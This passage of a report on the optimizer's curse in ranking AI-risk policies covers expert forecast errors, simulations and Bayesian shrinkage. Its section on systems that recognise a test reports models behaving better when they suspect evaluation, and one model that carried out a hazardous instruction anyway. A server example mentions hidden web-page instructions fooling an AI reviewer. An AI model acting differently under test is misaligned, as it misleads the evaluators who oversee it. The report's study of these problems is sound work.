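These errors are centred on zero on the logarithmic scale, but the estimates are not unbiased in the sense used so far. An estimate ten times too high is further from the truth, in percentage points, than one ten times too low. With $\tau=1$, the average estimate for a single policy is about 14 times its true risk, because $e^{(\ln 10)^2/2}\approx14$. (The model also has to be modified for large risks, since no probability can exceed 100%.)

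The proof that the lowest estimate is too low on average assumed unbiased estimates, so it doesn't apply here without adjustment. With two equally risky policies and $\tau=1$, the lowest estimate is below the true risk 75% of the time and typically too low by a factor of 3.7, but its arithmetic mean is about 1.5 times the true risk. The mean is raised by a few enormous overestimates, which occur when both estimates are too high.

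Dividing every estimate by 14 would make each one unbiased on the ordinary scale, but the lowest of ten would then typically be about 490 times too low instead of 35. A team that reports an estimate as "unbiased" should therefore specify the scale, because a policy-maker who multiplies the estimate by the number of lives at stake needs one that is unbiased on the ordinary scale.

### Errors in the baseline and errors in the effect

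The factor of 35 is based on the assumption that experts make a separate order-of-magnitude error for each policy. But much of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be whatever the policy. An expert who thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible will give low estimates for licensing, a pause and unrestricted release alike.

Suppose the risk is 10% if nothing changes, and a government is considering ten policies, each of which would truly cut the risk by 20%, to 8%. Experts estimate each cut without bias, but with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a typical estimate of the cut lies between 5% and 35%. The largest of the ten estimates will average $20+1.54\times15$, or about 43%, so the best-looking policy will appear, on average, to reduce the risk to about 5.7%.

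There is no regret, but the government believes it has removed 4.3 percentage points of risk when it has removed 2. If the policy is worth adopting only if it removes at least 3 points, the government has made a mistake by adopting it.

An error in the baseline has a different effect. If $\hat b$ is the estimated baseline and $\hat c_i$ the estimated cut from policy $i$, the estimated risk is

$$\hat r_i=\hat b\,(1-\hat c_i).$$

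Changing the baseline $\hat b$ rescales every estimate but doesn't change their ranking. The best-looking policy would have an estimated risk of 0.57% if the experts put the baseline at 1%, and about 17% if they put it at 30%. In this example, selection makes that policy's estimate too low by a factor of only 1.4, while a mistaken baseline could easily make it wrong by a factor of 10.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. This argument is persuasive when a decision depends on the level of risk, as when a government weighs AI against other threats or refuses to accept a risk above some limit. It is less persuasive against ranking rival rules, because the rules share the same baseline risk, which does not affect their order. But the ranking still depends on how well experts can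 judge the rules' effects, and there is very little evidence on that.

The baseline cancels out of the comparison only if the same people assess every policy. Suppose a different expert assessed each of ten equally risky policies, and the experts disagreed about the baseline as widely as the tournament's forecasters did about AI extinction, with a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The lowest estimate would typically be more than 400 times too low. The government would mostly be choosing the policy assessed by the least worried expert.

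Even a single panel can estimate the total risk correctly but rank the policies wrongly if it misjudges the sources of that risk. Suppose the true risk is 10%, with 3 percentage points from misuse of AI and 7 from AI systems escaping their operators' control, but the panel believes the split is 6 and 4. Vetting customers would cut the misuse risk by 60%, and a pause would cut the loss-of-control risk by 60%. The panel would rank vetting first, although a pause would reduce the total risk more.

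| | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Pause | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The panel recommends vetting, which has a regret of 2.4 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who gave similar ratings in their survey may have had different causal pathways in mind, so experts' agreement on a total is weak evidence that a panel could rank policies.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

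Few published forecasts compare catastrophic risk under rival AI policies. *AI risk and policy forecasts*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes an early attempt, a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute. Teams of AI specialists and professional forecasters considered possible government policies and coordination between laboratories, but much of their forecasting was about intermediate outcomes rather than catastrophe itself. For example, they put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus cautioned that the results had "low to moderate resilience".

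The clearest estimates of what safeguards would achieve concern biological attacks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's figures were:

- 0.3% as a baseline;
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus;
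- 0.4% if AI did so, but companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

Taken at face value, the published medians imply that the two safeguards cut the risk by 68% and remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. Estimating the optimizer's curse across several rival packages would require knowing how much the experts disagreed about that cut, which can't be determined from the medians.

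The same study found a large error that all the packages would share. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This timing error changes how urgent the safeguards are but may leave their order unchanged.

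Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to consider a world with "pragmatic mitigations". The number of risks estimated to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years fell from 18 of 24 to five, although all 24 stayed above 5%. Because the experts judged the mitigations together, the result can help a government decide whether to act, but not which measure to choose.

Forecasts conditional on something other than a policy may not show what a policy would do. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. This doesn't imply that a law slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%, because progress might instead be slow because the technology proved harder than expected. A world where that happened would differ in many ways from one where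 governments had held back a technology that worked.

#### Larger panels

Asking more experts helps only with the errors that differ between them. Suppose each expert's estimate for a policy contains a personal error of one order of magnitude, and a team averages $m$ experts on the logarithmic scale. If the experts also share an error of half an order of magnitude about that policy, perhaps because they have all read the same optimistic report on licensing, the standard deviation of the average is

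$$\sqrt{0.5^2+\frac{1^2}{m}}.$$

With five experts, the error in the average estimate has a standard deviation of 0.67 in log10 units, and the lowest estimate for ten equally risky policies is typically about 11 times too low. An unlimited number of experts would reduce this factor only to 5.9, because averaging does not remove the error they share. Without that shared error, five experts would be enough to reduce it to 4.9.

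The precision of a panel's average can therefore be misleading. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their panel's average of 21.5%. That interval reflects how much the experts differed, and they stress that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The interval could be narrow even if the whole panel had misunderstood a danger.

### A simulation of ranked threats

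With no true risks to check against, titotal invented some for the simulated ranking of 100 threats mentioned earlier. The program works as follows:

1. It draws true probabilities of extinction for 100 threats from a power law. The density falls in proportion to $p^{-2}$, starting from a minimum of 1 in 10 million.
2. It multiplies each by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, which titotal chose after examining the spread of expert forecasts. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
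3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth.

Over several thousand repetitions, the top threat typically appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, but its true chance was nearer 1 in a million. The median overstatement was a factor of about 60,000.

The formula for equally risky options gives almost the same answer. If all 100 threats were equally dangerous, the highest estimate would typically be about 100,000 times too high, as in the bottom right corner of the earlier table. The power law reduces this only modestly, because it puts 90% of threats within a factor of ten of the minimum, while errors in the estimates commonly reach a factor of 100.

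A government looking for the safest policy would pick the lowest of the same 100 estimates, which would be too low by a similarly huge factor. But a government is unlikely to face errors that large when it uses one panel to compare policies, because titotal's two orders of magnitude come from disagreement about the overall level of risk.

#### Sensitivity to the assumptions

Titotal varied the assumptions one at a time. Ranking ten threats instead of 100 lowered the overstatement to a factor of about 1,000, and ranking 1,000 raised it to about a million. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplied the overstatement by roughly 100. A steeper power law made little difference, but a flatter one, in which a few threats really did stand out, reduced the overstatement noticeably. Even when the simulated researcher underestimated threats by an average factor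 of 1,000, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was at least ten times too high.

In another version, half the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were "speculative", with errors of two orders. Both groups' true risks came from the same distribution. In the median case, the leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. An untried rule would benefit from its noisier estimate, as the little-tested policies did in the earlier example.

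#### Objections and replies

Titotal considers the power law the assumption most likely to be wrong. It fits many measures of danger, such as deaths in terrorist attacks, but those data compare small and large events of one kind, while the simulation compares different kinds of threat. Titotal replies that the overstatement persists under a wide range of assumptions, and that a distribution with a thinner tail would bunch the threats closer together and make the curse worse. The point about thinner tails doesn't address heavier ones. If a few threats are thousands of times more dangerous than the rest, they can still rank highest despite large errors in the estimates, and titotal accepts that a sufficiently extreme combination of assumptions removes the overstatement.

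The simulation also treats errors as independent, which titotal acknowledges probably exaggerates the effect. There is some evidence that real errors are not independent, because the program usually produces a different winner each run, while real rankings keep putting AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases near the top. Titotal's explanation is that the people who make these rankings know and influence one another, so an early overestimate of AI risk could have spread. The tournament only partly supports this. Its superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their records rather than for an interest in extinction, also ranked AI above nuclear war by 2100, but the participants had seen earlier experts' estimates before they answered.

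Another objection is that leading threats attract extra scrutiny, which should expose an overestimate. Titotal replies that scrutiny works in medicine because further trials can settle a dispute, but no trial can measure the probability of extinction. Even if debate reduced a 50,000-fold error by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high. The stalemate that Karger and colleagues observed supports this reply, since debate can't be correcting large errors if it changes hardly any minds.

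Experts have more evidence to check their estimates against when the options are policies. They can't observe the catastrophe a licensing rule is meant to prevent, but they can find out whether companies comply with it, how many dangerous requests get through, and whether developers move abroad. The errors that decide the ranking arise in the estimates of how much each policy reduces risk, and those findings would inform these estimates even if experts never agreed on the baseline risk.

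## Errors that more testing does not remove

Evidence about compliance and blocked requests helps only if the experts are studying the right dangers. A risk model lists the routes by which a catastrophe could happen and gives each one a probability. A route that nobody lists adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. Such an omission is a *model error*, a wrong or incomplete description of how the catastrophe could happen. Running more of the same tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the description.

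### A route that nobody listed

Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent manage its servers and worries that the agent will destroy all its data. Under one policy, an employee must approve each risky command. Under the other, a second copy of the model does the approving. The company's risk model covers honest mistakes that the reviewer fails to catch. It leaves out hostile instructions hidden in a web page, which an employee would notice but which would fool the second copy as easily as the first. The annual risks, per 1,000, are:

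| | Human review | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Listed route | 3 | 1 |
| Unlisted route | 0 | 6 |
| True risk | 3 | 7 |

If the tests measure the listed risks with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 2 in 1,000, automatic review gets the lower estimate 76% of the time. With a hundred times as many tests, the standard error falls to 0.2 in 1,000 and automatic review almost always gets the lower estimate. The extra testing raises the average regret from 3 to 4 in 1,000, because the company chooses the safer policy only when random errors make it look better, and the errors are now almost never large enough to do that.

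The ranking would not have changed if the omission had lowered both estimates equally. But a risk model usually describes some policies better than others, and choosing the lowest estimate favours policies whose hazards the model misses. Suppose ten policies each have a true risk of 5 in 1,000, and for each there is an independent 10% chance that the model omits a hazard accounting for 4 of those 5. The company measures everything else perfectly. The policy with the lowest estimate has an omitted hazard 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a policy named in advance, and the lowest estimate averages 2.4 in 1,000. Analysts also overestimate risks, for example by counting one hazard twice, but the company rejects policies whose estimates are raised this way.

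### Models that stay biased on separate data

A common precaution against the optimizer's curse is to choose a policy using one set of data and evaluate it on another. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail when the evaluation relies on a predictive model. The paper covers rules that assign, for example, a treatment to each patient or a city to each refugee. The records contain only the outcomes of the decisions people made, so analysts fit a model to predict what would have happened under other decisions.

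Let $Q(x,a)$ be the true risk of action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\hat Q(x,a)$ be the model's prediction. The residual is $R(x,a)=\hat Q(x,a)-Q(x,a)$. For a policy $\pi$ that takes action $\pi(x)$ in situation $x$, the average estimate is

$$E[\hat Q(x,\pi(x))]=E[Q(x,\pi(x))]+E[R(x,\pi(x))].$$

The last term is the bias. If the residuals are pure noise, a model fitted to separate data will have different ones, and they will average zero for the chosen policy. But if every model of this type underestimates the risk of the same actions, the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. The policy takes those actions often, because the first model made them look safe. (Bastani and colleagues work with benefits, so their bias is positive where this one is negative.)

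Their simplest example can be adapted to AI risk. Suppose a developer can choose what share of an agent's actions needs human approval. Risk falls steadily as the share rises to 99%. Beyond that, the reviewers can't keep up and start approving everything, so at 100% the whole reduction has disappeared. The developer has unlimited data, spread evenly over all settings, and fits a straight line to the risk reduction, starting from zero at 0%. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6% of the largest possible reduction. Because the predicted reduction keeps rising with the share, the developer picks 100%, where the line predicts 99.5% of the largest possible reduction but the true reduction is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical.

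A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Analysts keep such models from fitting noise by using *regularisation*, which pulls uncertain effects towards zero. In the second example, almost all the refugees in the records went to city B, and employment depends only on a personal characteristic. It is barely possible to tell from the records whether the characteristic matters in both cities or only in city B, so the regularised model divides its effect equally between the two explanations. The model then wrongly predicts that people who score low on the characteristic would do better in city A. Its predictions are accurate for people like those in the records, and new data from the same source reproduces the mistake.

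Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee matching with 43 cities. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate when every city was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000. Model-based evaluation produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range claimed in published studies of real refugees. The size of the false gain varied with the type of model. Refitting the models on resampled data left the false gain unchanged for one type, reduced it for another and nearly removed it for a third. The third type still had large errors in other versions of the simulation.

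The simulation shows how large the bias can be when analysts evaluate a policy with the same model used to choose it, or with resampled versions of that model. It didn't use independent data for the evaluation models, so the claim that separate data doesn't help rests on the two mathematical examples. The simulation also doesn't show that the real matching schemes failed. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one team that had proposed such a scheme produced estimates that don't depend on a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues accept that these estimates establish real gains.

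Such estimates use only the cases where the past decision matches the new policy's, and weight them to make up for the rest. They are unbiased if analysts know the probability of each past decision, but very noisy when there are many possible decisions. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, enough to fit a convincing model but too little for an unbiased check to show that it is wrong. Estimates of catastrophic risk are likely to fall in this range, since a developer may have millions of records of ordinary behaviour but no catastrophes.

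A developer can avoid the problem by counting failures in realistic runs of each finished candidate instead of predicting them. The problem returns when part of the evidence comes from a model, for example one that simulates the tools an agent uses.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Someone who suspects an unlisted hazard can allow for it without knowing what it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the analysis is flawed, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the risk if it is sound and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is

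$$(1-f)\,r_{\text{sound}}+f\,r_{\text{flawed}}.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the possibility that the report is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

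A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a model error is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

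The probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed is much harder to estimate. If the reader had put it at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would have been only two in a billion. A flawed analysis can also reach a reassuring conclusion that happens to be right. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven had about 30 steps and put the annual risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion.

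Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an analysis could just as easily lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, nearly any other figure is higher. This asymmetry is strongest for the lowest estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With a figure that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

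This matters for ranking as well as for the level of risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe after a flawed analysis is 1 in 1,000 for each of two policies:

| | Novel policy | Familiar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | 1 in a billion | 10 in a billion |
| Chance that the analysis is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total risk | 1,001 in a billion | 110 in a billion |

The novel policy has a tenth of the stated risk but about nine times the total risk.

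Selection also raises the chance that the analysis behind the chosen policy is flawed. Suppose each of 20 policies has an analysis with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed analysis always produces a lower figure than a sound one. The policy with the lowest figure then has a flawed analysis about 2% of the time. The same formula gives a total risk of about 20 in a million for that policy, compared with about one in a million for any policy named in advance.

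Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the original example, that would bring the total back to about two in a billion. Two teams working from the same list of hazards would not produce independent arguments, because both would miss any hazard missing from the list.

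### Writing down more of the ways to fail

Another response is to lengthen the list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, sort AI catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on history misses most of the imagined ones. Suppose a type of event $k$ would happen $\lambda_k$ times a year with an average loss of $\xi_k$, and the analyst would take it into account anyway with probability $\pi_k$. The average error in estimated annual losses is then

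$$\sum_k(\pi_k-1)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k,$$

which cannot be positive. For one type of event with a 2% annual rate, an average loss of $10 billion and a 25% chance of being taken into account, the estimate is too low by an average of $150 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated exercise to reduce this error. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The organisers add the result to the total, publish it and commission another story. The exercise is modelled on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological car bomb in Atlanta. Keeping the groups separate lets the underwriters give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability.

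The case for the exercise is theoretical, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. Their formula measures the analyst's error only against catastrophes that the writers have imagined, and they warn that a long list of these could make the writers overconfident. There are also no outcomes to check the underwriters' figures against.

Listing more routes to catastrophe helps compare policies only if analysts search each policy about equally well. Suppose a familiar policy and a new one each have ten routes to catastrophe, and each route adds 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk. If analysts find eight routes for the familiar policy and three for the new one, the new policy appears to have less than half the risk, although the two are equally dangerous. Without the search, both estimates might have been near zero, so an uneven search can create a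 preference for the policy that people understand less well.

### Systems that recognise a test

Omissions and flawed arguments are mistakes by analysts, but a policy can also lower its own estimate. If an AI system behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test will be below its rate in use. Let $r$ be the failure rate in real use, $q$ the share of tests that the system recognises, and $s$ its failure rate in those tests. If it behaves normally in the tests it doesn't recognise, then as the number of tests grows, the estimate approaches

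$$(1-q)\,r+q\,s$$

instead of $r$. Suppose model X fails in 1 of every 1,000 real runs and recognises 20% of tests, while model Y fails in 3 of every 1,000 and recognises 80%. Neither fails when it recognises a test. Their estimates approach 0.8 and 0.6 in 1,000, so the developer picks Y, which is three times as dangerous. A fresh set of tests of the same kind would favour Y again.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given a random test transcript and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. A developer choosing between an old model and a new one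 therefore can't assume that test recognition affects both risk estimates equally.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. For three open-weight models, runs in which the written reasoning mentioned a possible test were unsafe less often than other runs. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% in runs that mentioned a test and 39% in the others. If suspicion caused that whole difference and every test aroused it, the measured rate would be too low by a factor of about 1.6. But suspicion may be more common in tasks where the danger is obvious, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one run, a model concluded that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then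 carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

Recognising a test can even make a model behave worse. It may take a risky action because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or comply with a harmful request because it thinks the test is measuring its abilities. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should record what kind of test a model believes it is in, since different beliefs affect behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness they measure.

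Even if models' ability to recognise tests raised as many risk estimates as it lowered, it would still distort the choice between policies, because the developer would reject models that behave worse in tests than in use and keep those that behave better. Developers can reduce this error by making tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations, but not by running more tests that models can recognise.

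### Goodhart's law and very large searches

These problems resemble Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, the colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The online essay *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* calls the combination of this law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse".

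The optimizer's curse can occur even when nothing reacts to the measurement. When a developer picks the best of ten finished models, the choice does not change the models or the errors in their risk estimates. In Hanoi, the bounty on rat tails changed what the rat catchers did, so the number of tails stopped reflecting the number of dead rats. If a developer chooses among models that already recognise tests, the error comes from selection. But if it trains a model on those tests until the model passes, the training may act like the bounty and teach the model to behave well only in tests.

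The essay suggests that trying harder to optimise a measure can leave people worse off. A reader objected that the optimizer's curse cannot cause this, because someone who picks the best-looking option will be disappointed but will still do better on average than someone who tries less hard. The objection holds when the errors are random and similar in size for every option. It fails when some options have much larger errors than others, as with the nine little-tested policies earlier in this report, or when the lowest estimates are low mainly because hazards were omitted.

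The second exception becomes more serious as the developer compares more policies. With random normal errors, the understatement grows slowly, reaching only about 4.9 standard errors for a million equally risky policies, and more testing can offset it, which isn't true of a rare blind spot in the risk model. Suppose ordinary policies have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, which the developer estimates correctly, but one policy in 10,000 has a true risk of 100 in 1,000. Nearly all of that policy's risk comes through a route missing from the risk model, so the developer estimates its risk as 0.1 in 1,000.

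| | Search of ten policies | Search of a million policies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of including a blind spot | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| Average estimated risk of the choice, per 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average true risk of the choice, per 1,000 | 1.1 | 100 |

The larger search cuts the estimated risk to a tenth but makes the true risk about 90 times higher. The risk model is accurate for 99.99% of policies, so checking a random sample of them would probably reveal no errors.

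Training can find blind spots faster than random search. Each adjustment moves the system towards a lower estimated risk, either by making it safer or by exploiting an error in the estimate. Bastani and colleagues describe optimisation as in effect an adversarial search for a model's remaining errors. People comparing ten policies can also examine why each one looks safe, which they can't do for a million.

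A wide search can also find policies that are actually safer. Suppose one policy in a million has a true risk of 0.1 in 1,000. The larger search would then find about one such policy, along with about a hundred that have the same estimated risk but a hidden hazard. More tests of the listed routes couldn't distinguish them, and a developer choosing among them at random would pick a dangerous one about 99% of the time.

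## Correcting the estimates with Bayesian shrinkage

A developer can correct its risk estimates for random error without running another test, although no calculation can reveal a hazard that the tests didn't cover. It moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves noisier estimates further because luck can affect them more. A policy that looks unusually safe has probably benefited from some luck, so the correction raises its estimated risk. In their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler describe adjustments of this kind as disciplined scepticism.

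### Normal errors

The calculation needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for a policy's true risk before anyone has seen its estimate. Suppose the true risks in a group of policies follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\omega$, and the estimate for policy $i$ has a normal error with standard error $\sigma_i$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities to give the *posterior*, the distribution for the true risk after taking the estimate into account:

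$$p(r_i\mid\hat r_i)\;\propto\;\exp\left[-\frac{(r_i-m)^2}{2\omega^2}-\frac{(\hat r_i-r_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right].$$

The exponent is quadratic in $r_i$, so the posterior is also normal. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its mean:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{m/\omega^2+\hat r_i/\sigma_i^2}{1/\omega^2+1/\sigma_i^2}=(1-w_i)\,m+w_i\,\hat r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

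The posterior mean is an average of the group mean $m$ and the estimate, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). If the noise in the tests is much larger than the variation between policies, the estimate's weight $w_i$ is close to zero and the posterior mean stays near $m$.

Suppose the true risks of ten policies vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the tests have a standard error of 1 point. Then $w_i$ is one half for every policy. The lowest estimate averages 2.8%, and shrinkage moves it halfway to the group mean, to 3.9%. The true risk of the policy with the lowest estimate also averages 3.9%, so shrinkage removes the average understatement. But the developer still releases the same policy, because moving every estimate halfway to 5% doesn't change their order. The safest of the ten has an average true risk of 3.5%, so the regret of about 0.45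 points remains.

Shrinkage can change the choice when precision varies. Take the earlier example of one well-tested older policy (true risk 4%, standard error 0.5 points) and nine lightly tested newer ones (5% and 2 points). With a prior mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 point, typical results are:

| | Estimate | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 4% | 0.8 | 4.2% |
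| Newer policy with the lowest estimate | 2% | 0.2 | 4.4% |

A developer that chooses the policy with the lowest posterior mean picks the older policy, which is the safest, about 67% of the time, compared with 5% if it chooses the one with the lowest estimate.

Denrell and Liu argued in 2012 that when some scores are much less reliable than others, the top-scoring option may predictably not be the best. A reader cites their paper in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a forum discussion of an essay by the former charity analyst Christian Smith. The reader suspects that the problem may disappear if the chooser knows how reliable each score is. In the example of the ten policies, knowing this removes most of the problem.

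The result depends on the prior mean, though. With a mean of 3% instead of 5%, the posterior means would be 3.8% for the older policy and 2.8% for the newer one. The developer would then favor a barely tested policy because of a mistaken assumption that policies are generally safer than they are.

The same formula works on a logarithmic scale, which suits expert estimates. In the earlier example of ten rules for releasing AI systems, errors of one order of magnitude made a true risk of 7% look like 0.2% for the safest-looking rule. Suppose a government knows that the true risks of such rules centre on 7% and expects them to differ by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6. Each estimate then gets a weight of 4%, and the posterior median for the safest-looking rule is 6.1%. The posterior mean, which is the figure to multiply by lives at stake, is 6.8%. In practice the government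 would have to estimate the centre from the same ten figures, and that estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.

### Why the average surprise disappears

Let $D$ stand for all the estimates together. The posterior mean for policy $i$ is $\tilde r_i=E[r_i\mid D]$, and the chooser now picks $i^*$, the policy with the lowest posterior mean. Since $D$ determines this choice, $E[r_{i^*}\mid D]=\tilde r_{i^*}$ for every possible set of estimates. Averaging over all those sets gives

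$$E[r_{i^*}]=E[\tilde r_{i^*}].$$

The true risk of the chosen policy therefore equals its reported risk on average, however many policies the developer compares. This result doesn't require normal or independent errors, and it holds for any method of choosing a policy from the estimates alone. Picking the policy with the lowest posterior mean also gives the lowest expected true risk of any choice based on the same estimates.

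The original estimates were also unbiased, in the sense that for a fixed true risk they were right on average over repeated tests. Posterior means are right on average given a fixed set of estimates, which is the useful property here because the chooser has the estimates and doesn't know the true risks. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", as quoted in a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

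The result holds only if the prior matches how true risks are really distributed, the assumed errors match the real ones, and the calculation includes all the relevant test results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta, contrast two situations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. If a company tests many different changes to a product and estimates the effects of those it launches, it needs no further correction for selection as long as its prior is sound. If it tests a single change repeatedly and uses only the tests that the change passed, it does need a further correction.

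The second situation could easily arise in AI safety. In an earlier example, a policy whose true risk was above the developer's limit still had a 16% chance of passing any one test. A developer that keeps retesting such a policy will need about six attempts on average to get a pass. A posterior mean calculated from the passing test alone leaves out the five or so failures before it.

### A prior for rare failures

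Normal distributions are a poor description of failures that a test might see once or never. A convenient alternative is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to $r^{a-1}e^{-br}$ and whose mean is $a/b$. The number $a$ is its shape and $b$ is its rate. If failures are rare, the probability of $x$ failures in $n$ runs is close to a Poisson probability, which is proportional to $r^x e^{-nr}$. Multiplying the two gives

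$$r^{a-1}e^{-br}\times r^{x}e^{-nr}=r^{a+x-1}e^{-(b+n)r}.$$

This is another gamma distribution, with shape $a+x$ and rate $b+n$, so the posterior mean is

$$\frac{a+x}{b+n}=\frac{b}{b+n}\cdot\frac ab+\frac{n}{b+n}\cdot\frac xn .$$

It is again a weighted average of the group mean and the estimate. The prior has the same effect as adding $b$ earlier runs, $a$ of which failed, where $a$ need not be a whole number.

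Suppose policy A has no failures in 1,000 runs and policy B has one failure in 40,000 runs. The developer thinks that policies of this kind fail in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average, and considers two priors with that mean. These are the results per 100,000 runs:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures divided by runs | 0 | 2.5 |
| Posterior mean with $a=0.5$, $b=5{,}000$ | 8.3 | 3.3 |
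| Posterior mean with $a=0.01$, $b=100$ | 0.9 | 2.5 |

By the raw estimates, A is safer. Under the first prior B is safer, and under the second A is safer again.

The two priors have the same mean but describe very different groups of policies. Under the first, true risks vary moderately, and about a third of policies have a risk above 1 in 10,000. A thousand runs without a failure provide little evidence about A's risk, so its posterior mean stays close to 1 in 10,000. Under the second, about 86% of policies have a risk below one in a billion. Only about 4% are above 1 in 10,000, but their average risk is about 1 in 400. A policy that dangerous would usually fail at least once in a thousand runs, so A, which had no failures, probably belongs to the harmless majority. B's single failure is strong evidence that B is not part of that majority.

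Among priors with a mean of 1 in 10,000, the preference switches from B to A when $a$ falls below about 0.034. The developer would find it hard to justify by intuition a view on whether $a$ is above or below that number. With rare events, the shape of the prior can determine which policy the developer releases, even when everyone agrees on the average risk.

### Learning the prior from the group

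A *hierarchical model* treats the parameters of the prior as unknown too. It gives them their own probability distribution and updates it with the results for all the policies. *Empirical Bayes* is a shortcut that uses only the best-fitting parameters.

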